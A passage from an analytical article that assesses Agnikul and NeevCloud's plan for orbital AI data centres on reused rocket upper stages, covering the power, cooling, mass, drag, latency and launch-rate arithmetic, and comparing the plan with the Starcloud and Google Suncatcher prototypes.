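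To run the computers at full power through the shadow, the batteries must deliver 10 kW for 36 minutes, or 6 kWh. New Space Economy's *NASA State of the Art Report* (2024) gives up to 265 Wh per kilogram for small-satellite batteries, so a battery that could be drained completely would weigh 23 kg. But deep discharges wear out lithium batteries, and this one must last about 17,000 cycles in three years. If engineers limit each discharge to 30% of capacity, a reasonable figure for that many cycles, they need a 20 kWh battery weighing 76 kg. For a pilot of one to three months, they could allow much deeper discharges and use a lighter battery.

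The panels must also be larger, because in 56 minutes of sunlight they have to run the computers and replace the energy used in the dark. If 10% is lost in charging and discharging, they need to produce 17 kW and cover 42 m². These figures may be low, because the International Space Station puts 60% of its solar power into its batteries while in sunlight, according to Electronic Design, compared with about 42% in this calculation.

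Agnikul plans to avoid heavy computing in the Earth's shadow. Ravichandran told Rediff that the units would switch to a low-power mode there for jobs such as transmitting data and return to full power in sunlight, as imaging satellites already do. This is a sensible way to save weight, but an equatorial unit with 10 kW of chips would average 6.1 kW of computing and lose 39% of its possible output. To reach 10 million requests a day, it would have to handle 190 a second in sunlight, instead of 116 a second around the clock.

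A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this loss. At 400 km it has no eclipses for about eight months of the year, but around one of the solstices the Earth's tilt puts part of each orbit in shadow, for up to 25 minutes. A unit that idled during those eclipses would still deliver about 93% of its possible output over the year.

| Unit with 10 kW of computers at 400 km | Panel area | Battery for computing | Average computing power |
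|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial orbit, running continuously | 42 m² | 20 kWh | 10 kW |
| Equatorial orbit, idling in shadow | 25 m² | None | 6.1 kW |
| Dawn-dusk orbit, idling in shadow | 25 m² | None | 9.3 kW |

Idling in the Earth's shadow is less attractive for the customer than for the designer. Sen told NDTV that AI chips account for most of the hardware's cost, and under this plan an equatorial unit's chips would be idle for more than a third of its life. The unit would stop heavy work over places where the local time was between about 7.20 pm and 4.40 am, but border surveillance, one of NeevCloud's main proposed uses, presumably matters at night. The "continuous" service promised in the announcement would need either batteries or help from other satellites in sunlight.

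### Getting rid of 10 kW of heat

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, which a satellite can lose only by radiation. The *Spacecraft Thermal Control Handbook, Volume I* gives the law that governs this:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power radiated, A is the surface area and T is the surface's absolute temperature in kelvin. The Stefan-Boltzmann constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1, and is above 0.8 for most radiators. With an emissivity of 0.9 and a radiator at 300 K (27°C):

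A = 10,000 / (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴) = 24 m²

A flat panel that radiates from both faces would need to be half that size, 12 m². Running the radiator hotter, at 350 K (77°C), would cut the radiating surface to 13 m², because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. But the chips would have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow into it, and hot chips wear out sooner.

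The stage is a cylinder 1.3 m across, with about 4 m² of outer surface for every metre of length, so 24 m² would take nearly 6 m of it, a third of the length of the whole rocket. Half of that surface would face the Sun at any moment. The unit therefore almost certainly needs unfolding radiators as well as unfolding solar panels.

The calculation so far also leaves out the heat that a radiator absorbs. In NASA's full balance, heat from the electronics, direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth and the Earth's infrared glow must equal the heat that the spacecraft radiates and stores. A surface that absorbs 20% of sunlight takes in 272 W per square metre when it faces the Sun. It can radiate 413 W per square metre at 300 K, which leaves 141 W for cooling the electronics. In full sun, the radiator would therefore have to be about 71 m² instead of 24 m². Good coatings absorb less than 10%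 when new, but NASA warns that they darken in orbit, some substantially, which matters more for a five-year unit than for a three-month pilot.

Nani's plan to point the radiators away from the Sun works well in a dawn-dusk orbit. In an equatorial orbit, the satellite passes between the Earth and the Sun once per lap, and the side facing away from the Sun then directly faces the sunlit Earth. For a while that side would absorb about 190 W per square metre of infrared and up to 70 W of reflected sunlight, leaving well under half its cooling capacity. A spacecraft can store some heat and release it later in the lap. If its radiators move separately from the panels, it can also turn them edge-on to both the Earth and the Sun. At 300 K, edge-on radiators would need a surface of about 30 m².

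Ravichandran, one of the founders, told Rediff that cooling is "much more efficient" in space because the surroundings are close to absolute zero. He is right about the temperature, but it makes little difference. If space were at 100 K instead of about 3 K, a radiator at 300 K would lose only about 1% of its cooling power. The satellite is limited by how little heat a warm surface can radiate. At these temperatures, moving water removes far more heat per square metre than radiation does, so a computer on the ground can manage with a cold plate the size of a hand.

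Moin's remark that cooling "comes naturally" is true of the last step, radiating heat into space, which needs no machinery. But the heat first has to get from 500 chips to the radiators. Nani told NDTV that the craft could manage "without complex cooling systems", which is plausible for a few hundred watts. For 10 kW, the designers would probably need a pumped liquid loop or heat pipes, which carry heat by evaporating and condensing a fluid.

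A.K. Bhatt, the retired general who heads the Indian Space Association, told Inc42 that the claim that cooling is easy in orbit is only a half-truth. Priya Krishnamurthy, a director at the server company Altos India, told Computer Weekly that orbit reduces the need for conventional cooling equipment, but that removing heat in a vacuum still takes highly specialised engineering. Sen told Computer Weekly that a satellite can "simply radiate excess heat into space", but in the same interview he listed heat among the project's serious difficulties. Agnikul says it has worked extensively on radiative cooling. Neither Agnikul nor Sen's company gives a radiator area or an operating temperature in these interviews, and both figures are needed to settle the question.

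Sen's argument about power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the energy a data centre uses to the energy that reaches its computers, is better. He expects a ratio close to 1.0 in orbit because no energy goes into chillers, and this is about right. Battery losses would add around 4% to an equatorial unit that ran continuously, and pumps, pointing and radio would add a little more. But PUE counts only energy, and cooling a satellite mainly requires extra area and mass.

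### What fits into 500 kg

The hosting platform's 100 kg allowance looks too small for a 10 kW unit. Rigid folding solar panels in NASA's list mostly produce 30 to 85 W per kilogram, while the lighter flexible ones reach 100 to 140 W. At 100 W per kilogram, 10 kW of panels would weigh 100 kg, leaving nothing for a radiator, battery or radio. New Space Economy gives an upper limit of 165 W per kilogram, at which the panels would weigh about 60 kg. The radiators might weigh another 60 to 75 kg, assuming an area of 12 to 15 m² at 5 kg per square metre.

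Part of the power and cooling equipment must therefore count towards the customer's 300–350 kg, unless the first units use much less than 10 kW. The two allowances total at most 450 kg. A unit that idles in shadow would have about 280 kg of that left for computers, structure and everything else, or a little over half a kilogram per chip, which seems feasible. Running continuously in an equatorial orbit would add about 150 kg of panels and batteries and leave less than half as much for the rest.

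Ravichandran argues that Agnikul's design is more compact than its rivals' because the rocket and the data centre share hardware. They can share the structure and perhaps the flight computer, but a normal upper stage has no large panels or radiators to share. The mass budget depends on Agnibaan carrying 500 kg, the target for an improved rocket. If it can carry only 300 kg, the older figure, the same 10 kW unit has only about 130 kg left for its computers, even if it idles in shadow.

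### Drag at 350 and 500 km

Big panels catch more air. The drag force on a satellite is:

F = ½ρv²C_dA

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the orbital speed, A is the frontal area and C_d is the drag coefficient, about 2.2 for a satellite. At average solar activity, ρ is roughly 9.5 × 10⁻¹² kg/m³ at 350 km and 7 × 10⁻¹³ kg/m³ at 500 km. In an equatorial orbit, panels that track the Sun turn from edge-on to face-on to the air and back as the satellite circles the Earth, so 25 m² of panels have an average frontal area of about 16 m².

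The force is about 10 millinewtons at 350 km, nearly 14 times the 0.7 millinewtons at 500 km. The larger force is only about the weight of a gram on the ground, but it acts continuously. Small chemical thrusters with an exhaust speed of 2.2 km per second would burn about 140 kg of propellant a year to hold a unit at 350 km, and about 10 kg a year at 500 km. Electric thrusters, which use solar power to expel gas much faster, could do the same with about 20 kg a year at 350 km and 1.5 kg at 500 km.

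Without thrusters, a 700 kg unit with these panels would fall out of orbit in about a month from 350 km and about a year from 500 km. At the lower end of the altitude range, the four-to-five-year lifetime that Sen gave Inc42 is plausible only with electric propulsion.

Lower drag is another reason to prefer a dawn-dusk orbit. The Sun shines from the side of the satellite's path, so panels facing it travel almost edge-on through the air.

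Flying lower has few advantages beyond a heavier payload and a shorter signal path. The extra 150 km of altitude adds 1 millisecond to a signal's trip up and back.

### Low latency, for a few minutes at a time

NeevCloud treats latency, the delay between sending a request and receiving a response, as a main reason to compute in orbit. Inc42 reports a latency of less than 10 milliseconds and Computer Weekly less than 15, while NDTV quotes Sen as promising less than half a second. Sen contrasts the figure of less than 10 milliseconds with 100 to 200 milliseconds for data centres on the ground.

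The low figures are physically possible if they cover only the signal's travel time. A radio signal takes 2.7 milliseconds to reach a satellite 400 km overhead and return. When the satellite is only 10 degrees above the horizon, it is 1,440 km away and the round trip takes 9.6 milliseconds. For a satellite at an altitude of 500 km, the round trip at the same angle takes 11.3 milliseconds, which is over the first limit.

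But the user also waits for the computer. At 25 tokens a second, a 50-token answer takes two seconds, so the few milliseconds of travel make little difference. Simple jobs, such as checking one camera image for a vehicle, can be much quicker. "Less than half a second" is a safe promise for these jobs, though less than 10 milliseconds would be hard to achieve.

The comparison with the ground is unfair too. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 km away takes 10 milliseconds, plus some delay in the network's equipment. Delays of 100 to 200 milliseconds occur when the data centre is on another continent or the network is poor. W.Media quotes NeevCloud's claim that over 80% of the world's population lives more than 200 milliseconds from the nearest AI data centre. Distance cannot explain that, because in 200 milliseconds light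 can travel through 20,000 km of fibre and back, and 20,000 km is halfway round the world. If the claim is correct, the delay comes mostly from slow or roundabout networks, and better cables or a data centre in the region would help most of those users.

NeevCloud has a stronger case for people with no cable connection, such as ships' crews and soldiers at remote posts, who would need a satellite link anyway. An ordinary communications satellite can pass their requests to a data centre on the ground, and the extra trip down and back up takes only about 3 to 10 milliseconds if a ground station is in view. Putting the computer on the satellite avoids depending on the ground station and saves that time, though the saving is too short to notice for most requests.

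A single satellite also spends little time above any one user. At 400 km, it is at least 10 degrees above the horizon only for places within about 1,340 km of the point beneath it. If it orbited above the equator, a user on the equator would get a pass of about six and a half minutes every 99 minutes, or a little over an hour and a half of contact a day. If all NeevCloud's customers were in one such place, the satellite would have to answer about 1,700 requests a second to handle 10 million a day, compared with 116 a second if the requests were spread evenly over the day.

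An exactly equatorial orbit would be a poor choice for the first customer because India lies north of the equator. Seen from Bengaluru, at 13 degrees north, a satellite in that orbit at 400 km would climb only about 8 degrees above the horizon. North of about 20 degrees it would never rise, so Delhi and India's borders with Pakistan and China would always be out of range. An orbit inclined by 10 or 15 degrees would serve southern India better, though not on every lap. NeevCloud needs a more steeply inclined orbit to reach the northern borders. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would pass within range of Delhi two or three times a day, around sunrise and sunset.

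The companies' answer is to use a constellation of units. Ravichandran told Rediff that the units would communicate with one another and with the ground, and Sen told Inc42 that if one failed, others would take over its work. Working units would also have to hand over to one another every few minutes, as each passes out of a user's range, and the next unit must receive any unfinished conversation.

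At least 15 satellites at 400 km would be needed to keep one always in range of every point on the equator. Continuous coverage of the whole Earth would take well over 100, since each satellite reaches only about 1.1% of the surface. The 30 to 40 units planned for 2027 could therefore serve a band of latitudes but not the whole world. If Agnikul can launch 600, a user would have six or seven in range on average. NeevCloud's proposed uses include remote surgery and autonomous vehicles, which cannot rely on the service until the constellation is dense enough for overlapping coverage.

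A single unit is much better suited to processing data collected in space. Imaging satellites collect more data than they can easily send down during a few minutes of contact, and Computer Weekly reports that analysing the pictures in orbit would reduce how much they have to transmit. A computer on the same platform as a camera can work without a user in range and send its findings down on the next pass. Ravichandran's example of a hosted payload is a camera, and a first unit could process the camera's images with far less than 10 kW.

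## March to October 2026: preparing the first orbital flight

Agnikul cannot use any of these designs until an Agnibaan reaches orbit. The company will make its first attempt on Mission-02 and spent much of 2026 firing engines on the ground to prepare.

### Engines on the test stand

Agnikul fired two engines together in October 2025 and three in February 2026. Firing engines together is harder than firing them separately, because a rocket will turn or shake if its engines light at different moments or push unequally. Each engine has two electric pumps, one for each propellant. DT Next's *Agnikul achieves India first with triple semi-cryogenic engine cluster test* reports that engineers calibrated the three engines' six pumps and six motors, and tuned six speed-control algorithms, so that the engines would ignite, run and shut down together. In May 2026 Agnikul fired four engines together,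 according to Indian Defense News' *Agnikul Cosmos Successfully Test‑Fires India’s First Four‑Engine Semi‑Cryogenic Cluster* (2026).

Financial Express' *Not Just ISRO* reports that Ravichandran says commercial missions need three engines. Three engines with the 25 kN design thrust of Agnikul's earlier plans could lift at most 7.6 tonnes. Each would have to produce over 46 kN to lift the full 14-tonne rocket. Ravichandran must therefore be assuming either a lighter Agnibaan or a stronger engine.

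Agnikul does have a larger engine, Agnite, and announced a successful firing on 25 March. Agnite is a metre long, and Business Today's *Agnikul Cosmos tests Agnite* calls it the world's largest rocket engine printed as a single piece. Agnikul claims it can produce one in seven days. Moin told Business Today that the test showed the company's propulsion was ready for "multiple launches per quarter". One engine is not enough to show that, because a regular launch schedule depends on making many engines that behave alike. Rediff's *Indian Startup Agnikul Cosmos Achieves Milestone with 3D-Printed Rocket Engine Test* (2026) reports that Agnikul still had to set up the production line.

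The October firing was more informative because engineers varied Agnite's thrust and then ran it for longer than some engines need to burn during ascent, as Indian Defense News' *Agnikul’s Agnite Engine Clears Key Throttling And Endurance Test Ahead of Mission-02* (2026) reports. Varying the thrust matters most during descent. A nearly empty booster (the first stage) might weigh 1.2 tonnes, which takes only 12 kN to support, so one 25 kN engine at full power would push it back up. Agnibaan's electric pumps make it easier to adjust the thrust. In The New Indian Express' *Chennai-based Agnikul Cosmos demonstrates largest single-piece 3D-printed booster engine test*, Moin says Agnite can be used for both ascent and descent because a liquid-fuelled engine can start more than once.

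The February cluster must have used a smaller engine than Agnite, since Agnikul described the March test as the first of an engine that size with electric pumps. The May test seems to have extended the February one, so Agnikul has probably not yet fired several Agnites together. It may need to do so before Mission-02. The choice of engine is also uncertain. Moin referred to Agnite as the booster engine when discussing the mission in July, but according to an October report, the rocket will use the older Agnilet.

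Firing engines on a stand also leaves the rest of the stage untested. Several engines drawing on the same tanks can starve one another of propellant, and their heat and vibration can damage nearby electronics. In September, Agnikul opened a facility in Chennai where it can fire a complete stage for its full flight burn time. Business Standard's *Agnikul Cosmos opens two units, scales infra for reusable rockets* (2026) reports that engineers will also inspect recovered stages there and requalify them for another flight. A second new unit makes more than 10 high-pressure gas vessels a month, in sizes up to 3,500 litres. A full-duration firing of the Mission-02 booster would be much better evidence that the launch is close than another engine test.

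### Three first attempts on one flight

Agnikul set out its plans for Mission-02 in July. After the two stages of the Agnibaan separate, the company will attempt a controlled descent of the booster into the sea, where a crew will try to recover it. The upper stage will go on to orbit and keep working there as a platform. Indian Defense News' *Agnikul Cosmos Targets Historic Booster Recovery With Mission-02 In 2027* (2026) mentions scientific experiments and technology demonstrations as possible uses for the platform.

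If the recovery succeeds, it will be India's first of an "orbital-class" booster, meaning one from a rocket powerful enough to reach orbit. The booster itself returns well before reaching orbital speed. Landing in the sea is easier than landing on the barge that Agnikul eventually wants to use, but salt water is bad for engines, so a booster recovered from the sea would be more useful for inspection than for a second launch.

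Agnibaan has never separated its stages in flight, lit an engine in a vacuum or reached orbit, and it must do all three before the platform test can begin. An illustrative calculation might assume a 60% chance that the rocket reaches orbit and, if it does, a 70% chance that the platform lasts a month and a 50% chance that the booster survives its descent. The platform would then have a 42% chance of success, and the whole mission a 21% chance.

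Most of that risk comes from the first orbital attempt, and trying to recover the booster need not add much to it, because the booster has finished lifting the upper stage before it starts its descent. Blue Origin also tried to recover the booster on the first flight of its large New Glenn rocket, in January 2025. The rocket reached orbit, but the booster was lost. The company landed the next one that November.

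But the extra tests add some risk. Landing equipment and software can go wrong on the way up, and a small team has to divide its attention. The launch must also wait for the slowest of the three projects. If the rocket fails early, Agnikul learns nothing about recovery or the platform.

Recovering the booster also reduces the payload, because the booster has to keep some propellant for its descent. Astrobase, a Bengaluru start-up designing a much larger rocket, expects one version to carry eight tonnes to low Earth orbit if it discards the first stage and three if it recovers it, according to Indian Defense News' *165 Falcon 9 Launches Vs India's 5* (2026). SpaceX gives up roughly a quarter of Falcon 9's payload when it lands the booster on a ship. If Agnibaan's 500 kg target assumes a discarded booster, the same proportions would leave it with 190 to 375 kg. NeevCloud's satellite and its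 hosting platform together need 400 to 450 kg, so Agnikul may have to choose between recovering the booster and launching a data centre of the advertised size.

Agnikul's argument for doing everything at once is mainly commercial. Ravichandran told Republic World's *Into the Blue* that single-use rockets date from a time when countries went to space for one-off goals. He thinks frequent and profitable flights require "rapid reuse, complete flexibility and modularity", and he wants Mission-02 to demonstrate all of these. In its July announcement, carried by Rediff, the company called reusability a prerequisite for competing and cited SpaceX's more than 650 flights with reused Falcon 9 boosters, some of which have flown up to 35 times.

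An ordinary test flight would throw away its booster and leave its upper stage in orbit anyway, so trying to use them adds little cost. That is a good reason to combine the tests on a development flight, but not to put an expensive set of AI chips on it.

Moin acknowledged that extending the upper stage's life takes the company into "territory that few teams globally have operated in", and said engineers had spent a year strengthening the systems involved. S. Somanath, a former chairman of ISRO, joined the board as an observer in July and called the technical strategy "coherent and defensible". He knows the subject well, but as a board observer he isn't an independent judge.

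### Vikram-1 as a comparison

On 18 July 2026, another Indian start-up, Skyroot Aerospace of Hyderabad, launched Vikram-1 from Sriharikota and became the first private Indian company to put a rocket into orbit. The Pioneer's *India’s private space era takes off with Mission Aagaman* (2026) reports that the four-stage rocket lifted off after a short hold for a navigation problem and deployed all its main payloads at 450 km. Vikram-1 can carry up to 350 kg to low Earth orbit.

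Succeeding on the first attempt is unusual. Mukherji's 2026 article is headlined *SpaceX took 4 attempts. India's space start-up needed just 1*. Rocket Lab's Electron, the rocket most similar to Agnibaan because it also has electric pumps, reached orbit on its second attempt, in January 2018. Safety officers had ended the first flight because of a fault in ground equipment.

Vikram-1 is good evidence that a private Indian company can build an orbital rocket and get it through the country's approval process. It is weaker evidence about Agnibaan, because the two rockets are designed differently. Vikram-1's first three stages burn solid fuel, so they need no pumps, but Skyroot can't throttle them or restart them for a landing. A full-size Agnibaan has eight liquid-fuelled engines with 16 pumps between them. Skyroot also aimed only to reach orbit and deploy its payloads, not to recover a booster.

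Skyroot took three years and eight months to reach orbit after its suborbital flight in November 2022. If Agnikul takes as long after its own, it will reach orbit around the end of January 2028. One company's history is only a rough guide, and Skyroot's task was easier in some ways because its suborbital rocket had tested more of the flight, climbing to 89.5 km while Agnikul's reached only 8 km.

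### A launch date that moved into 2027

In November 2025, The Free Press Journal reported that Agnikul planned to put small satellites into orbit in 2026. A month later, Ravichandran told Das (2025) that a first commercial launch in 2026 was very likely, though he had not set a date. In March 2026, the company still expected to have a prototype data centre in orbit by the end of the year. The July announcement of Mission-02 gave no launch date. By October, the target was the first half of 2027, which Ravichandran repeated to Jacob on 13 November.

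This delay of about six months follows earlier targets of 2021, 2022 and 2025, so the planned launch has slipped by about six years in six years. The recent engine tests make the current date more credible than the earlier ones. But to launch by the end of June 2027, Agnikul would have to test complete stages, assemble the rocket at Sriharikota and obtain authorisation within about seven months of the agreement with Andhra Pradesh. A launch in the second half of 2027 or later seems more likely.

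Agnikul has not publicly committed to carrying NeevCloud hardware on Mission-02. Ravichandran told Das that the next launch would have commercial clients but did not name them. The July announcement does not mention NeevCloud. In November Jacob named NeevCloud as the first customer, but quoted Ravichandran as saying only that the next launch would show the reusable rocket and the upper-stage technology.

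The flight could still carry a small test computer. Nani hopes to keep the first upper stage working for one to three months, which would be long enough to learn something from the computer. If Mission-02 carries nothing from NeevCloud, the prototype must wait for a third Agnikul flight, which has no public date, and the data centre would then be further behind schedule than the rocket.

### What the ₹200 crore is for

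On 25 September the Technology Development Board, a body under India's Department of Science and Technology, signed an agreement to support a new version of Agnikul's rocket, the Agnibaan Reusable Launch Vehicle, with ₹200 crore (about $21 million) from the government's Research, Development and Innovation Fund. The board has an initial ₹2,000 crore to invest, according to its *Research, Development and Innovation (RDI) Scheme* (2026), so Agnikul's share is a tenth of that amount.

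The agreement is meant to take the rocket's technology from "TRL-4 and above" to TRL-8. NASA developed technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 to 9, to describe how close an invention is to regular use. The board has not published its tests for Agnikul.

| Level | Meaning | Example for a reusable rocket |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Basic parts work together in a laboratory | An engine runs with its pumps and controls on a bench |
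| 5 | The parts work in realistic conditions | An upper-stage engine restarts in a vacuum chamber |
| 6 | A prototype system works in realistic conditions | A complete stage fires on the ground for its full flight time |
| 7 | A prototype works where people will use it | A test stage returns from a real flight |
| 8 | The finished design passes its tests and is ready for service | The final rocket flies, and crews recover both stages |

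Level 9 means the system has been proven on regular missions, so Agnikul would not yet have a routine launch service even if it succeeded completely under this agreement.

NDTV Profit reports that the board will provide the ₹200 crore through optionally convertible debentures, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Indian Defense News' *TDB-DST Funds Agnikul’s Agnibaan Reusable Launch Vehicle With ₹200 Crore* (2026) explains that the fund allows long repayment periods and releases money as companies reach milestones. The announcement does not give Agnikul's milestones, so the ₹200 crore is best read as the most the company will receive.

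Agnikul will also have to find money elsewhere. The Department of Science and Technology's *Research, Development, and Innovation (RDI) Cell* says the fund can normally cover up to half of a project's assessed cost. Unless the government made an exception, the reusable rocket's assessed cost must therefore be at least ₹400 crore.

### An upper stage that returns, or one that stays

The September agreement seems to conflict with the data centre plan. According to the news agency IANS, the project goes beyond recovering the first stage and works towards "full-system reusability". The design includes a reusable upper stage with its own propulsion for the descent, but an orbital data centre unit is useful only while its upper stage stays in orbit.

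One stage could in principle do both jobs, working in orbit for a few years and then returning to Earth, but this would be very difficult. To land, the stage would need protection from the heat of re-entry and a restartable descent engine that burns storable propellants. Ground controllers would also have to fold or discard the solar panels and radiators before the stage entered the atmosphere. Each kilogram of landing equipment on the upper stage would leave one kilogram less for the customer's computers.

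Building two versions of the upper stage would be more practical. One would release a satellite and return within hours or days, while the other would carry computers and stay in orbit. They could share an engine, tanks and electronics, and both would benefit from a reusable booster. But Agnikul would have to develop and test both versions, and the government's money for bringing one back would do little to help develop the other.

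Agnikul uses "fully reusable" more loosely than the government does, to include a stage that is given a second use in orbit. The government's definition requires the stage to come back, and the government will decide whether Agnikul has earned each payment.

### 200 launches a year

NeevCloud wants more than 600 units within three years. Each unit is the upper stage of its own rocket, so the plan requires more than 600 launches, or about 200 a year (one every 44 hours).

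SpaceX launched Falcon 9 165 times in 2025, fifteen years after its first flight and far more than any other rocket. India attempted five orbital launches that year, one of which failed. ISRO was aiming for seven in the financial year ending in March 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *ISRO Targets 7 Launches This Fiscal; Next Mission in 2 Months* (2026). Skyroot plans to build one rocket a month at its newest factory.

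Agnikul's launch targets are ambitious but still too low for NeevCloud. In December 2025 Ravichandran told Das that in two years the company would be launching 12 to 15 times a year, and that he hoped for 100 launches a year by 2030. Das also reports a plan for 100 missions over five years, which is hard to reconcile with 100 in the last year alone. Under the higher target, Agnikul might launch 15 times in 2028, 50 in 2029 and 100 in 2030. That would give NeevCloud about 165 units by the end of the decade, if Agnikul had no other customers.

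NeevCloud's nearer target of 30 to 40 satellites in orbit by 2027 is even less realistic. If Mission-02 flies at the end of June and carries the first of them, Agnikul would have to launch another every five or six days for the rest of the year.

Reusing the booster would help a great deal with manufacturing, though it would not remove the problem. With seven engines on each booster and one on each upper stage, the number Agnikul must build for 200 launches a year depends on how often each booster flies:

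| Flights per booster | New boosters a year | New engines a year | New engines a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,600 | 31 |
| 5 | 40 | 480 | 9 |
| 20 | 10 | 270 | 5 |

In 2025 Agnikul could reportedly make up to two engines a week. It would need nearly four a week even if it could reuse its boosters indefinitely, because each data centre keeps its upper-stage engine in orbit. The new pressure-vessel unit would also have to expand, since its output of a little over 120 vessels a year is too small to provide one for each of 200 upper stages, before counting any for the boosters.

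NeevCloud could build a large constellation faster by launching dozens of ordinary satellites at a time on a big rocket, as SpaceX does with its Starlink internet satellites. But those satellites would carry their own power and cooling systems, and NeevCloud would not need Agnikul's upper stages.

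## By October 2026: what other orbital computers had shown, and the launch price they need

Two American companies, Starcloud and Google, have already run data-centre AI chips in orbit. Each put the chips in an ordinary satellite rather than a converted rocket stage, and bought a place on a SpaceX rocket.

### Starcloud-1 and Google's prototype

Starcloud-1 launched in November 2025. According to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026), it is a 60 kg aluminium box the size of a small refrigerator, with five Nvidia GPUs. One is an H100, a chip designed for data centres on the ground that is roughly 100 times as powerful as any earlier computer in orbit. In December the satellite trained nanoGPT, a tiny language model, on the complete works of Shakespeare. The market research firm Sacra calls it the first spacecraft to train a language model.

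The satellite also ran one of Google's models. Observer calls it Gemini, but Information Age's *Pings in space* names Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download. Gemma seems more likely on a satellite with about 1 kW of power.

On 30 March 2026 Observer quoted Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, as saying the spacecraft was "performing better than we could have hoped for". The spacecraft had therefore lasted at least four months, longer than the one to three months Agnikul wants from its first converted stage. In a May statement, Starcloud described its computing as proven in orbit but didn't report how many hours the H100 had run.

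Google's prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher followed on 1 October 2026. Google built it with Planet, which operates imaging satellites, and launched it on SpaceX's Transporter-18, a flight shared by many customers (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips.

*We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced on 30 October the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit. The qualifier "TPU" matters because Starcloud's H100, a different type of chip, had answered requests months earlier. Hindustan Times' *Google's Project Suncatcher satellite sends first AI response from space* reports that engineers asked the onboard Gemma 4 model for a haiku and received it as the satellite passed over Svalbard, in Norway. Google will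 next test how the chips cope with heat and radiation, and it plans to launch two satellites in 2027 that can work together.

Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip* reports that the prototype's panels generate only 1 kW, so it can run one chip at a time for about 20 minutes. Information Age instead attributes the pauses between runs to heat, though the two explanations may both be right. A TPU can produce more than 100,000 W per square metre of chip, while a radiator sheds about 300 W per square metre.

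These flights are good evidence that ordinary AI chips can survive a launch and work in orbit for a while. They are much weaker evidence that NeevCloud's satellite would work, because it would need 10 to 15 times as much power as either of them and would have to run its chips for most of the day.

### Five years of radiation in a proton beam

Google had tested its chips on the ground before the launch. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports tests for two kinds of radiation damage. Electric charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers over months and years and degrades the chip. A single particle can also flip a bit or crash the computer, even when the chip is new.

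The researchers put a Trillium TPU and its host server in a beam of 67 MeV protons at the University of California, Davis. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and its memory. While it was on, they ran memory tests, calculation tests and a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models.

They expected a satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit, with shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad a year. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A five-year mission would therefore bring 750 rad. Dividing the doses in the test by 150 gives the equivalent time in orbit:

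| What happened | Dose | Equivalent time in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| A chip gave a wrong result without any warning | Every 14–20 rad | Every 5–7 weeks |
| A chip's memory had an error it could not correct | Every 44 rad | Every 3.5 months |
| The host's main memory caused a crash or reboot | Every 400 rad | Every 2.7 years |
| The host's processor caused a crash or reboot | Every 450 rad | Every 3 years |
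| The chip's memory began to behave irregularly | 2,000 rad in total | 13 years |
| The test reached its highest dose, with no permanent failure | 15,000 rad in total | 100 years |

The high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside the processor, was the first part to show cumulative damage, at nearly three times the five-year dose. This is encouraging for NeevCloud because the hardened chips it hopes to use tend to be slower and more expensive than ordinary ones, and Google's result suggests that shielded ordinary chips may be good enough for three to five years.

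But shielding is heavy. Aluminium 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square metre, so a box with half-metre sides would need about 40 kg. Tanks and other equipment around the computers would provide some of that protection. Agnikul's units would also receive less radiation than Google's satellite if they flew in low-inclination orbits, where the Earth's magnetic field deflects more of the incoming particles.

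The wrong results are harder to deal with because nothing signals them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip running one inference a second would produce about one wrong result per 3 million inferences, which they think is probably acceptable. They leave the effect on training for further study. If all 500 of NeevCloud's chips were as sensitive as a Trillium, the satellite would make about 12 silent errors a day, or one in every 830,000 requests. Smaller chips would probably make fewer. Errors at this rate hardly matter for a chatbot, but they do for remote surgery, which is one of NeevCloud's proposed uses. Running each job on two chips and comparing the answers would catch most of the errors but halve the satellite's output.

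A proton beam is also an imperfect substitute for the radiation in orbit. At the intensities the researchers used, it delivers five years' dose in between 45 seconds and about six hours, and cosmic rays include particles heavier than protons. Google launched the prototype partly for this reason. Semana's *La apuesta de Google por llevar la inteligencia artificial al espacio* (2026) quotes Beals as saying that some things can be tested only in space.

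### Does anyone lead in space-grade GPUs?

Ravichandran told Jacob on 13 November that "no one has a leadership" in space-grade chips. His claim was defensible that day if "space-grade" means that the maker designed and qualified the chip for space. Starcloud and Google had flown chips designed for the ground.

In practice, Nvidia was already well ahead. Its H100 had been working in orbit since the previous year, and Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* reports that in August SpaceX chose Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, for the Starmind data centre satellites. On 1 December, 18 days after Ravichandran spoke, Nvidia unveiled a version of Vera Rubin that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) describes their work as a codesign.

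However, Nvidia and SpaceX are building for much larger spacecraft. Each Starmind satellite should hold about 72 Nvidia chips and supply an average of 175 kW for computing, or 2.4 kW per chip. A 10 kW Agnikul unit could run four such chips. The market for the efficient 20 W processors that would suit NeevCloud is more open.

### Cowboy Space and the claim to be first

Agnikul has a direct competitor in Cowboy Space, a Californian company that also wants to turn upper stages into data centres. Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the share-trading app Robinhood, started it in 2024 as Aetherflux, to beam solar power from orbit to the ground. *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 the company announced its new name, the funding and a rocket whose upper stage would become a 1 MW data centre.

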